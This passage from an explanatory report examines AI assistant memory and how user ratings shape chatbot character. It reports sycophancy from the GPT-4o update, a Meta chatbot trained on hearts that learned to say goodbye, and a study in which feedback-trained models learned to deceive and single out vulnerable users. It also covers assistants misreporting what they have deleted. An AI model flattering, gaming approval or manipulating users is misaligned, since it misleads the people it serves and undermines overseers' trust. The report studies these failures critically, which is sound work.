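Keyword matching would miss requests like "from now on, call me Sam", as well as any made several messages earlier, and it could count "I can't remember the name of that film" as a request. The true share of unrequested entries may differ from 96%, but it would be below half only if the keywords had missed more than 900 requests.

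Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, found nearly the same result in a September study of 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Over 95% of memory entries had no detected request to remember something. Their program searched for phrases in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu, and accepted near matches to catch misspelled requests. They set the required similarity at 80% after checking 200 messages, because a looser rule counted questions like "do you remember the news?" as requests. The program could still have missed requests in a Nigerian language such as Hausa. Because the two studies agree, the result is probably not peculiar to one group of users, but both looked for keywords in the message just before each entry, so they share some errors.

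OpenAI's descriptions may add to the confusion. *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* describes saved memories as details that users have "explicitly asked" ChatGPT to remember. *Memory in ChatGPT* adds that ChatGPT may also save useful context by itself. Someone who had read only the first description would reasonably expect a short list of their own requests.

The contents of the entries may also surprise people. Dash and colleagues found psychological information in 52% of them, such as a note that a user feared failure when making major career decisions. But they defined psychological information broadly, to cover emotions, beliefs, knowledge, intentions and desires, and they counted preferences and goals as desires. A note that someone wants to learn Spanish would probably qualify, so the figure doesn't mean that half of the entries were intimate.

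OpenAI's policy is that ChatGPT should not save information about health, religion or similar subjects unless the user asks. Yet 35% of the participants had health information in their saved memories. This estimate is rough, because GPT-4o did the labelling, and two of the researchers who checked 100 entries agreed with it 74% of the time on average.

Dash and colleagues judged 84% of the entries to be directly grounded in what the user had said, though few users had asked ChatGPT to save them. Some of the other 16% may be correct inferences. But they amount to about 330 entries, or five for each user with saved memories, which is enough to make the list worth reading.

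A note can also mislead even when it is based on something the user said. Zaman and Hoque report that ChatGPT's memory sometimes recorded temporary symptoms as lasting diagnostic traits. For instance, if a user asked about a week of poor sleep, a note reading "has insomnia" would leave out that the problem was recent and might pass. The assistant may not mention that it saved the note, so the user may not know to correct it.

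Both studies examined only saved memories, for which ChatGPT leaves a record in the downloaded data. They don't show what the background process draws from past chats. Their data also predate the version that OpenAI introduced in June 2026, which is meant to depend even less on explicit requests.

### Asking the assistant what it remembers

The most natural way to check what an assistant remembers is to ask it, and OpenAI suggests doing so. Goel and colleagues tested how well this works with five memory systems, all connected to the language model GPT-5.6 Luna. One system put the recent history into the prompt. Three were the published systems Mem0, Letta and HippoRAG 2, and the researchers built the fifth, MilaMem, themselves.

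In 320 scenarios, the researchers filled the assistant's memory with facts about one topic and some unrelated ones, then asked the assistant what it remembered about that topic. Another AI model scored each answer on whether it was complete, gave the source of each memory and stated whether each memory was still current. Answers lost points for invented or unrelated details. The researchers also tested whether requests to delete or change a memory took effect.

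| Memory system | Score for describing its memory | Deletions that worked | Edits that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent history in the prompt | 84.0% | 0% | 0.6% |
| Mem0 | 80.7% | 0% | 2.4% |
| Letta | 65.9% | 19% | 3.7% |
| HippoRAG 2 | 81.6% | 0% | 3.7% |
| MilaMem | 82.6% | 47% | 3.0% |

A deletion counted only if the assistant had known the fact before the request and no longer revealed it afterwards. Some of the zero scores come from how the researchers connected the systems. HippoRAG 2 deletes only text that matches exactly, so it can't act on an ordinary request to forget something, and the connection to Mem0 left out its delete function. But Letta and MilaMem could act on such requests and still failed more than half the time.

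In the edit test, the user changed one fact, and the assistant then had to give the new answer to questions about other facts that depended on it, without also mentioning the old answer. For example, if someone has moved from Leeds to York, the assistant should stop giving a Leeds station as the nearest one. The best systems managed this for 6 of 164 requests. The test did not include ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and their rates could be quite different.

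Asking the assistant what it remembers is an unreliable check, partly because its answer normally depends on the same search as any other answer. In these tests, a search returned at most ten memories, so an assistant with thirty relevant ones could not report them all from one search. In the dinner example, if the user asked what the assistant knew about their cooking, a search that returned two memories could miss the one about warfarin. The model also writes its own account of what the search found, and it may omit or misstate something. Goel and colleagues' scores don't separate search errors from errors in the model's account.

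A user who asks an assistant "What have you learned from my corrections?" may be thinking of changes to the model itself. The model can read its notes when the software puts them into the prompt, but it has no similar record of what training changed in its parameters. It can still produce a fluent reply, just as Be My AI could apologise for a wrong phone number whether or not the correction had any lasting effect.

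Even an accurate confirmation that an assistant has removed a memory could easily mislead a user into thinking it has forgotten the fact. When MilaMem deletes something, it hides the memories it has matched to the request and reports which ones it hid. The hidden text remains in a separate log, and the report doesn't show whether other mentions of the same fact remain.

Users can learn more by reading the stored notes and then giving the assistant a task where that information should matter. Gemini has an option called "Try without personalization", which regenerates the answer without the user's information. ChatGPT's temporary chats have an unpersonalized setting that allows a similar comparison. Because answers vary by chance, the user would need to repeat the comparison a few times. The test can show that a memory affects answers to a certain kind of request, but it can't prove that a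 deleted memory will never return.

### Controls and the evidence for them

Goel and colleagues recommend memory pages, where people can view and change stored notes directly, because assistants describe and edit their memories unreliably. The evidence that these pages improve understanding is limited. *What should AI forget?* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which people judged a chatbot with memory more favourably when they could see its memories than when they could not. That result concerns people's opinion of the chatbot, not whether they could predict its behaviour.

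A memory page also helps only if it shows the text that the model receives. Anthropic states that Claude's page lists everything Claude remembers. If so, it resembles the word chart in EluciDebug, where users edited the same chart they were shown. ChatGPT's summary is less complete. Both ChatGPT and Gemini can show which personal information contributed to an answer, but OpenAI warns that its list may leave out some factors, and Google warns that the label "Your saved info" sometimes appears by mistake.

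A switch for each message would let people decide about each disclosure as they make it. For *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, Taheri, Tazike and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 disabled people in the United States. Memory saved participants from explaining their needs repeatedly, but it also brought their disability into conversations where it didn't belong. Even so, four of the eight who discussed a switch for each message didn't want one. Participants preferred controls based on where the assistant could use a piece of information, how long it kept it, who could see it and where it had come from.

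Xu and colleagues point out that users have to choose a temporary chat before the conversation starts, but may realise only later that they have said something they want the assistant to forget.

Separate personas or workspaces would give people some of the control over scope that Taheri and colleagues' participants wanted. Claude already keeps a separate memory for each project, and ChatGPT can limit memory to a single project. Someone could discuss a medical condition in one project and job applications in another. The rule is simple enough to learn, but the companies' descriptions include no evidence on whether people understand the boundaries or remember to work in the right project.

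Rules about categories of information have somewhat better support. Xu and colleagues asked 146 people about occasions when they had wanted an AI to forget something, and sorted the 179 incidents into 15 categories. Some, such as emotionally vulnerable experiences, would not appear on a standard list of sensitive data. The researchers then built FENCE, a filter that lets users choose categories in advance. It keeps any conversation containing something from those categories out of memory unless the user makes an exception.

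Fifteen people compared FENCE with the usual method of finding and deleting memories afterwards. They found FENCE more usable and trustworthy, and said they understood much better what the system would remember and why. But earlier experiments showed that people's ratings of their own understanding are weak evidence, and everyone in this small group had already wanted an AI to forget something. Blocking a whole conversation can also exclude useful details. For example, one remark about a family quarrel could keep the assistant from remembering the holiday dates in the same chat.

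Goel and colleagues measured how well a system follows rules about what not to remember. They added a filter to MilaMem and gave it instructions such as "Do not retain the user's health information." The test used 96 facts, each prohibited by one of 12 rules. Without the filter, MilaMem stored and recalled everything. With it, MilaMem recalled at most 15 of the 96 prohibited facts, but it also lost 164 of the 1,056 facts it should have kept, counting each fact once for every rule that allowed it. A user with a rule against saving health information could therefore still find an occasional health note, and might also wonder why the assistant had forgotten something harmless.

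A rule can instead apply when the assistant uses a memory. In another of Goel and colleagues' tests, the assistant wrote messages to other people, and a filter let sensitive memories through only when the task clearly needed them. The share of messages that revealed something inappropriate fell from 58% to 32%, while the share that the AI judge rated helpful fell from 75% to 70%. With such a rule, the assistant could still use the warfarin note for a recipe but leave it out of a letter to a landlord. The stored note would look the same in both cases, so the user could not tell from a memory page alone when the assistant would use it.

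A display could also warn people, before they send a message, about what a system might infer from it. Dash and colleagues built a prototype, Attribution Shield, that predicts which memories a message could produce and suggests a safer wording. They trained open models to imitate ChatGPT's notes, but the imitations were only about 60% similar to the real ones, so the warnings are guesses about what ChatGPT would save. More than 94% of the reworded messages avoided linking the sensitive information to the user, and they kept the original meaning according to an automatic comparison. That comparison doesn't measure whether people would accept the new wording or get equally useful answers.

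Some of the people Taheri and colleagues interviewed already reword their messages to describe what they need instead of naming their disability. For example, they ask for date ideas that are wheelchair accessible. They mention the diagnosis only for medical questions or when they expect naming it to help. A note made from a request that describes a need may still reveal something about the user, but it is closer to an instruction the assistant can use than a note that names a diagnosis.

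## How users' ratings and instructions shape an assistant's character

Users can affect the manner of all an assistant's answers, such as how warm, blunt or flattering they are. Someone who sets up a personal chatbot can describe a persona for it, such as a patient tutor or a supportive friend. The description goes into the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before a conversation begins, and it changes only that chatbot. Someone who rates an answer may instead help train the shared model, and so slightly change the assistant that everyone uses. People who write a persona can see its effect by talking to the chatbot, but people who press a thumbs-up button may never find out what it did.

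### Predicting a chatbot's character from its instructions

Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, tested how well people can predict the character their instructions produce. They asked 80 people in the United States to design a chatbot to give emotional support in difficult times. Each person wrote a system prompt of at least 100 characters, then predicted the chatbot's character on eight scales from 0 to 10, such as one from sycophantic to honest. 42 of them then saw a score for each trait, displayed as a ring of wedges with longer wedges for stronger traits. The other 38 saw only definitions of the traits. Everyone had ten minutes to chat with the bot and could rewrite the prompt at any time.

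The scores came from inside the model, not from anything it wrote. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Many traits correspond roughly to a direction in these lists, meaning that the numbers shift in a consistent way as the trait gets stronger. The researchers found the direction for empathy in three steps:

1. Another AI model wrote five pairs of opposite system prompts, one asking for compassion and the other for detachment, and 40 situations to respond to, such as a friend losing a job.
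2. The chatbot's model wrote a response for every combination, 400 in all. The researchers kept those that an AI judge thought showed the requested attitude.
3. They averaged the activations for the compassionate responses, did the same for the detached ones, and subtracted the second average from the first.

The result, b, is the trait's direction. To score a new system prompt, the program takes the activations at the end of the prompt, a, and projects them onto that direction:

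score = (a · b) / |b|

This resembles the similarity formula for searching memories, but it doesn't divide by the length of a. A prompt that moves the activations further in the trait's direction therefore gets a higher score. Suppose the lists had only two numbers, and the averages were (5, 2) for compassion and (1, −1) for detachment. The direction is the difference between them, (4, 3), which has a length of 5. A prompt with activations (3, 1) scores (12 + 3)/5 = 3. One with activations (−2, 1) scores (−8 + 3)/5 = −1, so it leans slightly towards detachment. The researchers then rescaled the scores for each trait so that the strongest prompts they had generated scored 1 or −1.

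People's predictions rose and fell with the scores. For empathy, the correlation was .68. But people misjudged the strength of 11 of the 15 traits that the researchers could analyse. They expected their chatbots to be more empathetic, encouraging, honest, truthful, funny and casual than the scores indicated, and less sycophantic, formal and serious. (The other two errors were small.)

The figure of 11 overstates the number of errors because the researchers counted the two ends of each scale as separate traits. A person who expects too much honesty on the scale from sycophantic to honest will usually also expect too little sycophancy. Three scales count twice this way, so the 11 errors come from only eight predictions per person. Even so, people misjudged at least one end of every scale.

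### How far the trait scores can be trusted

These errors are only as certain as the scores, which came from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model with about three billion parameters. To check the scores, Karny and colleagues had another AI write prompts that asked for each trait at a level from 1 to 5, and measured how closely the scores followed the requested level. They did not compare the scores with what the participants' chatbots wrote.

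| Trait | Variation in scores that the requested level explained (R²) |
|---|---|
| Empathy, sociality, formality, humour, toxicity | 0.73 to 0.90 |
| Encouragement, sycophancy | 0.56 to 0.57 |
| Hallucination (making things up) | 0.34 |

When someone's prediction about truthfulness disagreed with the score, the score could easily have been wrong. The researchers also used the same test prompts to choose which of the model's layers to read, so the match may look better than it would for new prompts.

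The units are a further problem. Karny and colleagues noticed that shorter prompts got more extreme scores than longer ones with the same meaning. A participant who described a kind chatbot at length could therefore get a modest empathy score just because the prompt was long. A prediction of 8 out of 10 would then count as too high even if the chatbot behaved exactly as the person expected. The researchers suggest that converting the ratings to another scale may also have made people's predictions look too extreme. Judging by the correlations, which depend less on units, people seem to have a fair idea of the direction in which their instructions shift a chatbot's behavior, but how badly they misjudge the size of the shift is still uncertain.

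After the chat, people who had seen the scores rated their trust in the chatbot at 5.60 out of 7, compared with 5.13 for the others (p = 0.042). Karny and colleagues conclude that the display increased trust. However, the people who saw it had started out slightly more trusting, and the change in trust from before to after the chat did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.437). The researchers also compared the groups on many other questions, so one p-value just below 0.05 is not surprising.

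Even if the display did raise trust, there is little sign that the increase was justified. People who saw the scores wrote an average of 1.64 different prompts, compared with 1.58 for the others. The two groups' chatbots had similar trait scores, and both groups felt about equally able to predict unwanted behaviour. The study didn't measure how reliable the chatbots were, so we can't tell from it whether any extra trust was warranted.

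People still found the display helpful, rating it 5.98 out of 7. One participant had asked for truth and honesty, noticed that the display showed little weight on either, and then received false information from the chatbot, so the display may have been a useful warning. Researchers could test whether the scores generally help by asking people with and without them to predict what their chatbot will say to new messages.

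### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A badly chosen persona affects one chatbot, but OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o changed the default character of ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The cause lay in the last stage of training, which rewards the model for high-scoring answers. OpenAI combines several signals into the score, including whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also included changes meant to make better use of memory and more recent data.

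Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It suspects the ratings in particular because users sometimes favour more agreeable answers. OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not publish figures on how much each change contributed, so the ratings are a likely cause but probably not the only one. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from earlier the same week, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback.

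OpenAI's tests before the release missed the problem. The automated test results generally looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. In an A/B test, which gives a new version to some users and compares their reactions with everyone else's, the users who got the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI relied on the users' reactions instead of its testers' doubts.

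User approval helped train the model and later helped it pass testing. If people tend to approve of flattery, a more flattering model will do better in both training and testing, so the test can't reveal what went wrong in training. The expert testers were useful because they judged the model by a different standard.

OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, feedback and early use had convinced the company that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The system prompt change was an instruction, much like one a user might write for a personal chatbot. Only restoring the previous version removed the effects of the training, which users could not have done themselves.

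OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releases, to let problems with a model's personality block a release, and to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It also promised to announce even subtle updates. It had not announced this update beforehand because it expected the change to be small, so people who noticed a new tone had to guess why.

Later models do not seem to have become more sycophantic. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) used an AI judge to rate how GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 and ChatGPT itself replied to 60 opening messages. The ratings for flattery and agreement showed no substantial upward trend over time. OpenAI's changes were meant to reduce sycophancy, but the lack of an upward trend does not show that they did.

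### How reasonable ratings add up

Nobody who pressed thumbs-up in early 2025 was voting for a chatbot that would encourage rash decisions. A small calculation shows how such a trait can still emerge. Suppose 1,000 people each compare two answers, one of which contains an extra compliment:

- 900 people choose the more useful answer. Compliments are unrelated to usefulness, so 450 of them pick the answer with the compliment.
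- 100 people find both answers equally useful and pick the friendlier one.

People choose the answer with the compliment 550 times, or 55% of the time. The formula that turns choices into reward scores therefore gives a compliment 0.2 points. Suppose also that people prefer a correct answer to a wrong one 71% of the time, because some errors are hard to spot. Being correct then adds 0.9 points. If the reward model adds the same amount for every further compliment, five compliments add 1.0 points, and a wrong answer with five compliments scores higher than a correct one with none.

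Nobody in this example asked for that answer or saw one like it. Nine in ten people ignored the compliments, and the rest used them only to break a tie. But the assistant's training favors whatever scores highest, and adding a compliment is easier than being right. Real reward models may not add up compliments so simply, and developers use other signals to limit the effect. In the GPT-4o update, those limits became too weak.

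Meta has published an experiment with real users that shows something similar. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict which of the Meta AI chatbot's messages would receive a heart, a reaction people gave to about one message in a thousand. They then trained three versions of the chatbot, keeping the weight given to helpfulness and safety the same but varying the weight given to hearts, and tested each version on at least a million user messages.

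| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts received | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The version that weighted hearts most heavily was more cheerful, but it also tried to end conversations. When one user typed gibberish several times, the chatbot kept saying goodbye. This happened because people often gave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to get one. Users probably meant something like "thanks, that was nice", but the reward model learned to associate goodbyes with hearts.

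The gain was tiny in absolute terms. Per million replies, the chatbot received about 280 more hearts and said "bye" in about 21,000 more messages. Han and colleagues write in their summary that helpfulness and safety were maintained, which is hard to reconcile with the 16% drop in their own helpfulness score. The reward model for hearts was also poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones and sometimes penalized justified refusals. But it predicted hearts very well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score correlated at .95 with the change in how many hearts people gave. A company that looked only at this figure would have thought the method was working well.

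Meta's later work on social chatbots relied less directly on users' reactions. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe 15 versions of a model that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Their main reward came from trained annotators, because users' reactions remained noisy even after filtering. They also discarded pairs of answers that differed too much in length or number of emojis, so that the reward model would not learn to prefer these features for their own sake.

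This did not always work. A reward model trained on user conversations preferred the twelfth version in more than 70% of comparisons, but people used that version less in a live test. Its emoji use had also risen sharply, and the team reduced it in later versions. The live test revealed the problem because users disliked the result, but it might not reveal flattery, which can keep people talking.

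Training on user approval can also teach a model to treat different people differently. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive to get good ratings. When only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable to these tactics, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with the rest.

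A problem like that is easy to miss. A tester who tried such a model with 50 randomly chosen types of user would have a 36% chance of including none of the vulnerable 2% (0.98⁵⁰). The other 98% of users could truthfully report that the assistant treated them well, even if their approval had helped to train it. The users in this experiment were programs, so the experiment shows what training on approval can produce, but not how often this happens in products.

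### Whether people recognise sycophancy

Ratings would do less harm if people marked down flattering answers. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested four versions of the same model, GPT-5.4-mini, and compared each version's behaviour with people's opinions of it. They instructed the "objective" version to judge claims on their merits and stay respectful, another to be mildly sycophantic, and a third to be strongly sycophantic. The fourth had no instructions about character.

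In one study, 200 people discussed social media moderation, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics with one of the versions. In another, 198 people asked one of the versions for feedback on two emails they had written. The table combines these results with automated tests. People gave ratings on a five-point scale, and each rating figure shows how much higher they rated that version than the objective one.

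| Version | Correct answers after repeated pushback | Sided with both people in the same conflict | Respect | Satisfaction | Improvement in emails (0 to 5 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 82% | 19% | – | – | 0.34 |
| No instructions | 60% | 25% | +0.78 | +0.64 | 0.29 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 45% | 41% | +0.71 | +0.47 | 0.32 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 9% | 63% | +0.81 | +0.52 | 0.24 |

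The strongly sycophantic version gave up nearly all its correct answers under pressure, yet people rated it about as highly as the version without instructions. The second column of figures comes from pairs of stories that described the same quarrel from each side. The strongly sycophantic version usually told both narrators they were not in the wrong. The differences in email quality were not significant.

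These ratings would be poor guidance for training. They would push a model away from the objective version without favoring mild sycophancy over stronger sycophancy, because people did not rate the three more agreeable versions significantly differently. The version without instructions was already quite sycophantic, agreeing with users' stated views 72% to 80% of the time in tests where a neutral model would average 50%.

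However, the study doesn't show that people prefer false answers, because the discussions were about matters of opinion and participants had little chance to see a version abandon a correct answer. Naveed and Fain also didn't vary tone separately from agreement. Participants may have disliked how the objective version expressed disagreement, so a more tactful version might be both accurate and popular. Participants also lost confidence in their views more often after talking to the objective version (14% of discussions, compared with 4% for the version without instructions). This may lower satisfaction, but it can be a sign of a good conversation.

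Other studies come closer to testing what people notice. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices solved problems with a highly sycophantic chatbot and a less sycophantic one. They felt they had improved more with the less sycophantic chatbot and that it offered more alternative ideas, but they mostly didn't attribute these differences to sycophancy. One participant thought they had gotten poor results from the highly sycophantic chatbot because they had asked it uninformed questions. Another thought it had offered no alternatives because the questions weren't open-ended enough.

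Yet when the researchers asked about chatbots in everyday life, 12 participants described chatbots contradicting themselves to agree with the user. So people may know that chatbots flatter and still miss it in the conversation they are having, and if they blame their own question, they have no reason to press thumbs-down.

People can apparently also tell when an AI supports their views, but they may think it has good reasons to, rather than seeing the support as bias. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people wrote comments about an AI after talking to it. They described it as objective or unbiased in 7% of comments about a sycophantic version and 8% of comments about a non-sycophantic one, a difference that was not significant. Most people didn't mention objectivity at all, so the comments are weak evidence of how they would have answered if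 asked. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), participants' perceptions helped confirm that a sycophantic version affirmed their views more than a neutral one did.

Some users recognise sycophancy and object to it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found serious concerns in about 9% of the discussions about ChatGPT it examined, including the worry that constant validation could reinforce bad decisions or encourage people to cut off friends. Some people lost motivation when they realised that their confidence in their work came from flattery. Others valued the same behaviour and compared it to the acceptance a therapist offers. The data does not show whether a thumbs-up came from someone who wanted comfort or someone who wanted an honest opinion.

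### What a rating button tells its user

Interfaces could at least show people what a rating may affect. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026) examined 40 products with AI features, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI, largely as they were in March 2025. Eight had no way to give feedback about the AI. Most of the other 32 did not indicate what would happen to a rating, including whether it would change the model for all users or only that person's recommendations. They also usually did not indicate who would see the rating or what data would be sent with it.

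Products that explained what happens to feedback often did so too late. Some showed the explanation only after the user had clicked thumbs up or thumbs down and had already sent the rating. Links labelled "Learn more" usually led to general policies that rarely explained how feedback is handled.

Frik and colleagues also tested a prototype with 13 eBay users. Participants disagreed about whether the thumbs referred to the AI's latest text or to the whole feature, and some thought the thumbs were only for voting and could not lead to a form for details. Many expected a thumbs-down to include the AI's answer and the conversation leading to it, but only two mentioned other data, such as location or purchase history. Most said reading a privacy notice did not change their understanding of how the company would use their data. The study was a collaboration with eBay with few participants, so it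 is better evidence of what can confuse people than of how many are confused.

Frik and colleagues cite help pages in which OpenAI, Google and Microsoft say they use feedback to help improve and monitor their products. But "improve" could mean changing the next answer, one person's account or the model that all users share. OpenAI was more specific after the GPT-4o update, stating that it uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to teach its models how to behave, but a user would have had to read a company blog post to learn this.

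Some of Frik and colleagues' advice could make misunderstandings worse. They recommend telling people how they will benefit from giving feedback, for example through more customized recommendations, because "model improvements" sounds like a benefit to the company. That would mislead users of a product that only pools ratings to train a shared model. Someone who rated an answer for its tone would expect their own assistant to change, and might take any later change as confirmation. Their recommendation to explain how the company will use the feedback matters more. Where it is true, a label could read, "We may use this rating to train the model for everyone. It won't change your current chat."
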